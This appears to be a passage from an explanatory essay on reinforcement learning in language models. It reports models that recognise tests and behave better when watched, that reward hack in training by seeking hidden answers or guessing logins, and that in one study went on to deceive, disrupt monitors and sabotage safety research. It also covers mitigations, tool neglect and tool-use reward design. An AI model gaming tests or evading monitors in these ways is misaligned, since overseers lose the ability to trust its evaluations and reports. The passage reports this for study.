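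The newest models are harder to test because they more often recognise when they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the independent researcher peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57% of attempts, and in 53% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, the same line cut the rate from 34% to 7%. Peralice spent a few days on this work, tested only one task, and calls the results tentative. If they hold up, a low rate in an obvious test is weak evidence of how Fable 5.2 behaves elsewhere.

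Anthropic's own figures give some reason for the same worry. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions. In 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic found signs that the model recognised a test and let this affect a substantive choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

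OpenAI partly checked whether suspicion of being tested explained Astra's improvement. It compared the two models again using only the coding tasks in which neither model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so stated suspicion doesn't account for the improvement, but suspicion that didn't appear in the reasoning might.

### Cheating that training rewarded

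Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, also reports how often training rewarded cheating, which evaluations do not show. Anthropic used another Claude model to search training episodes for attempts to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials. In a large group of coding environments, cheating earned a reward in about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts were far more common, occurring in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes on tasks that several models shared, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate.

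If the two sets of tasks are similar, only about one attempt in 300 succeeded. The model may keep trying because a failed attempt has little effect on its reward. If it searches for the answer, finds nothing, and then solves the problem properly, it still earns the full reward. A policy-gradient update that scores the whole episode then reinforces the search along with the solution, which is another example of the credit assignment problem.

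In another part of the training, models practised operating ordinary programs through a screen. A few tasks presented a login page without supplying a password, so training rewarded guessing one. Anthropic built new tasks with the same obstacle and found that all its production models tried to guess the login details in every attempt. In about 20% of attempts, Mythos 5.1 took more extreme measures to get past the login page. Anthropic audited every environment of this type and found that around half either encouraged cheating or made it possible.

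Anthropic had checked these environments for loopholes before training, but with older models that couldn't find some of them. Pan and colleagues' larger networks similarly found harmful behaviour that their smaller ones had missed. A reward that was safe for one model may not be safe for its successor, and Anthropic says reducing reward hacking in training becomes harder as models advance.

Cheating in training can also affect behaviour that has nothing to do with tests. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of models that had learned to reward hack in its production training environments. Rogero reports that learning to do so drastically increased other misbehaviour, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Further training with a comparison-based reward from human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual conversations, where people can easily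 judge an answer, but not from more complex tasks. It is unclear whether successful cheating as rare as Mythos 5.1's would have a similar effect.

### What has reduced cheating

The most direct remedy is to repair the test. Anthropic removed the faulty computer-use environments from future training until it could improve them, and added others that discourage cheating. It also found that weaker models can discover more loopholes in advance if they get more computing time and suitable instructions. Even after repairs, a more capable model may find a loophole that nobody has noticed.

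Developers can also penalise cheating that a monitor detects. But a model can avoid the penalty either by solving the task honestly or by cheating in ways the monitor doesn't detect, and METR cites evidence that strong training pressure leads to undetected cheating. METR recommends using the monitor to find faults in the scoring program and then fixing them.

OpenAI penalises cheating in training, and Astra's results suggest that the effect can carry over to unfamiliar tasks, though OpenAI made many other changes at the same time. Astra's written reasoning also gives monitors less evidence of misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and it is still looking for the cause.

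Telling a model not to cheat works unevenly. The table adds results for two earlier Claude models from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests on impossible tasks. In those tests, any apparent success has to come from cheating.

| Model and test | Added instruction | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, an AI research task | Do not cheat | 80% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, impossible coding problems | Do not hack the task | 45% | 37.5% |
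| Claude Mythos Preview, impossible coding problems | Do not hack the task | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, impossible computer-use tasks | Do not hack the task | 24% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, impossible computer-use tasks | Do not hack the task | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, simulated security tests | The internet is out of bounds | 12% | 0.4% |

METR tried three other instructions on o3, and its rate of cheating ranged from 70% to 95%. The rate was highest when o3 was asked to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended, but with only 20 attempts per instruction, the differences could be due to chance. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra responded better than o3, but Claude Opus 4.6 cheated less on the coding problems and more on the computer-use tasks when given the instruction. Astra's instruction was also more specific, since it named a boundary instead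 of forbidding cheating in general.

Anthropic also tried the opposite instruction in its November 2025 study. In *inoculation prompting*, developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. A model that then cheats is still following instructions, so training doesn't reinforce disobedience. Rogero reports that this contained the wider misbehaviour better than training on human feedback did, but adds that researchers poorly understand why it works and have found gaps in it.

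### Tools that a model ignores

Giving a language model a tool, such as a search engine, a calculator or a program that enlarges part of a picture, is like giving a game agent a new action. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and other software carries it out and returns the result. Like game agents with new actions, language models sometimes don't use tools that would help them.

*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a model tools to zoom, rotate, flip and draw on pictures. When the model was rewarded only for accurate answers, it often skipped the tools and guessed from the original picture. Sometimes it zoomed in once, with no real effect on its answer. Under another form of training, it often answered before using the tools, so they could not have helped.

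The early avoidance seen in game agents could produce this result. Suppose the model guesses correctly 60% of the time, and its clumsy first attempts at zooming lower that to 50%. Training on accuracy will then make zooming rarer, even if skilled zooming would raise accuracy to 80%. Adding direct supervision of tool use changed the behaviour. The model made an average of 3.4 tool calls per question during training, while most earlier systems made one at most. However, the comparison between types of training uses selected examples, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy the ignored tools would have added.

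*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) comes closer to counting missed opportunities to use a tool. It examines questions that a vision model, Qwen2.5-VL, persistently got wrong without a zoom tool. With the tool available, the model still got 370 of them wrong, and in 271 of those cases (73%) it never called the tool. In the other 99 it zoomed and failed, often because it enlarged the wrong area or made poor use of what it saw. Zooming would not have corrected all 271 answers, because some targets remained too small or ambiguous even when the model enlarged the right area.

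Training improved results with the tool mainly by removing mistakes the tool had caused on questions the model could already answer. It did much less to teach the model to correct its other mistakes by zooming. Merely describing the tool in the prompt had improved some answers and worsened others, and training reduced both effects. A developer who saw only the rising score might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to benefit more from the tool.

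### Paying for tool calls

Researchers often respond by rewarding tool use itself, which brings back the weighted sum. *Tool-to-Self* (2026) combines the terms of many recent rewards in one formula:

$$R = R_{\text{ans}} + \lambda_p R_{\text{proto}} + \lambda_s w(x) R_{\text{succ}} + \lambda_e R_{\text{eff}} + \lambda_a R_{\text{aux}} - \mu \max(0,\, n_{\text{tool}} - n_{\text{max}})$$

The terms reward, in order, a correct answer, a correctly formatted request, a successful call, evidence gained from the tool, and anything else that matters for the task. Each $\lambda$ is a weight, and the factor $w(x)$ depends on how much question $x$ needs a tool. Without $w(x)$, a model could collect the bonus for successful calls by making calls that contribute nothing, much as Whidden's Pokémon agent collected levels by buying Magikarp.

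The last term penalizes excessive use. If the limit $n_{\text{max}}$ is 4 and $\mu$ is 0.1, a model that makes seven calls loses 0.3. This may stop pointless repetition, but it also discourages a hard search that needs seven calls. The designer again has to find weights that make the model use the tool enough but not too much.

Designers also disagree about partial credit. *MATCH* (2026) contrasts Tool-N1, whose reward is all or nothing, with ToolRL, which scores the tool name, input names and input values separately. If the three parts count equally, a call with only the values wrong earns two-thirds of the full reward under ToolRL and nothing under Tool-N1. Partial credit gives a model something to learn from early in training. Tool-Zero changes how strictly it scores these parts as training goes on.

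*Tool-to-Self* instead aims to teach the model to manage without the tool. During training, it gradually replaces the tool's real output with the model's own prediction of that output. If this works, calling the tool would add nothing, so it would no longer strictly count as a useful feature left unused.

### When tool use collapses

A model may also start using a tool and then lose the ability during training. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) describes this in two small models. One, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, at first kept its tool calls separate from its ordinary replies. As training continued, it overused and mixed up the special markers that open a tool call or end a message, until its output no longer followed a valid format.

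The model hadn't completely lost the underlying skill, but its performance depended so heavily on a few markers that an error in them could hide what it had learned. Unlike a game agent that gives up on an action because it estimates the action's value to be low, the model failed because the form of the request was wrong. Raising the reward for successful calls might not fix this.

Training the models on examples of tool use before reinforcement learning helped. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct then learned smoothly, while Qwen3-1.7B still collapsed occasionally but performed much better before collapsing. According to *MATCH*, however, models that only imitate recorded tool use cope badly with unseen tools and unfamiliar kinds of input, which is one reason to follow the examples with reinforcement learning.

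### New abilities or stronger old ones

If a model never makes a useful tool call, reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce, so the model needs examples. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can give a language model new abilities or mainly makes it use its existing ones more reliably.

*Learning to Use Tools* (2026) samples 16 answers to each mathematics problem from models at several points in training. Reinforcement learning mostly increased the number of problems on which nearly all the answers were right. Problems that the model got wrong all 16 times remained hard. The training also made the model call its tool more often than it had after learning from examples, so reinforcement learning can increase the use of a tool that a model already sometimes calls.

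*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) gives general evidence for doubting that reinforcement learning teaches models new ways to reason. It finds that the *base model* (the model before reinforcement learning) could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. The range of problems a model could solve often shrank during training. Six popular algorithms gave similar results. Distillation from a teacher model did add new patterns of reasoning.

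Training can raise a model's average score while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts, and after training it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the base model has about a 99% chance ($1-0.95^{100}$) of solving each one, while the trained model can solve only the first.

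*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that a curriculum can help a model reason beyond the capacity of its base model. To see how this could happen, suppose a problem needs two steps, and the base model gets each right 1% of the time, independently. It solves the whole problem once in 10,000 attempts, so direct training would almost never produce a success. If the model first practises each step on easier problems until it gets each right 90% of the time, it will solve the whole problem in 81% of attempts.

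Whether that is a new ability depends partly on definition, since the base model could already perform both steps. It would have only about a 2.5% chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts, so a researcher who stopped there would probably call the ability new. With 100,000 attempts, the researcher would almost certainly find a solution and conclude that the base model already had the ability. Anyone who claims that an ability is beyond the base model therefore has to state how many attempts the model was given.

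Qu and colleagues' experiments support a middle position. When people supplied the first steps of a solution, reinforcement learning got further on hard problems than it could have unaided. Reinforcement learning is not always limited to strengthening abilities a model already has, since OpenAI Five began with random weights and went on to beat the world champions. The sceptical results apply to particular training methods, which have so far used far less exploration than a game agent gets from months of self-play.

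### Being told about a new feature

Unlike the game agents, a language model can learn what a new feature does from a description. OpenAI Five received buyback as an unfamiliar output and had to learn its use from wins and losses. The Pokémon agent's developers scripted Surf because the agent couldn't understand a description that any human player would. A language model told that a tool searches a company's records can infer when this would help, and sometimes use the tool correctly on its first attempt. If it misunderstands, developers can rewrite the description without retraining the model.

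A description of a tool doesn't give the model an incentive to use it, though. Qwen2.5-VL had a description of its zoom tool but didn't use it on most of the questions it continued to get wrong. A reward for correct answers can reinforce a lucky guess as strongly as careful inspection of the image.

Broad knowledge also changes how models find loopholes. The agent in CoastRunners found its lagoon by trial and error. A language model has already learned what scoring programs are and roughly where to find them, so it can plan an exploit in a task it has never seen.
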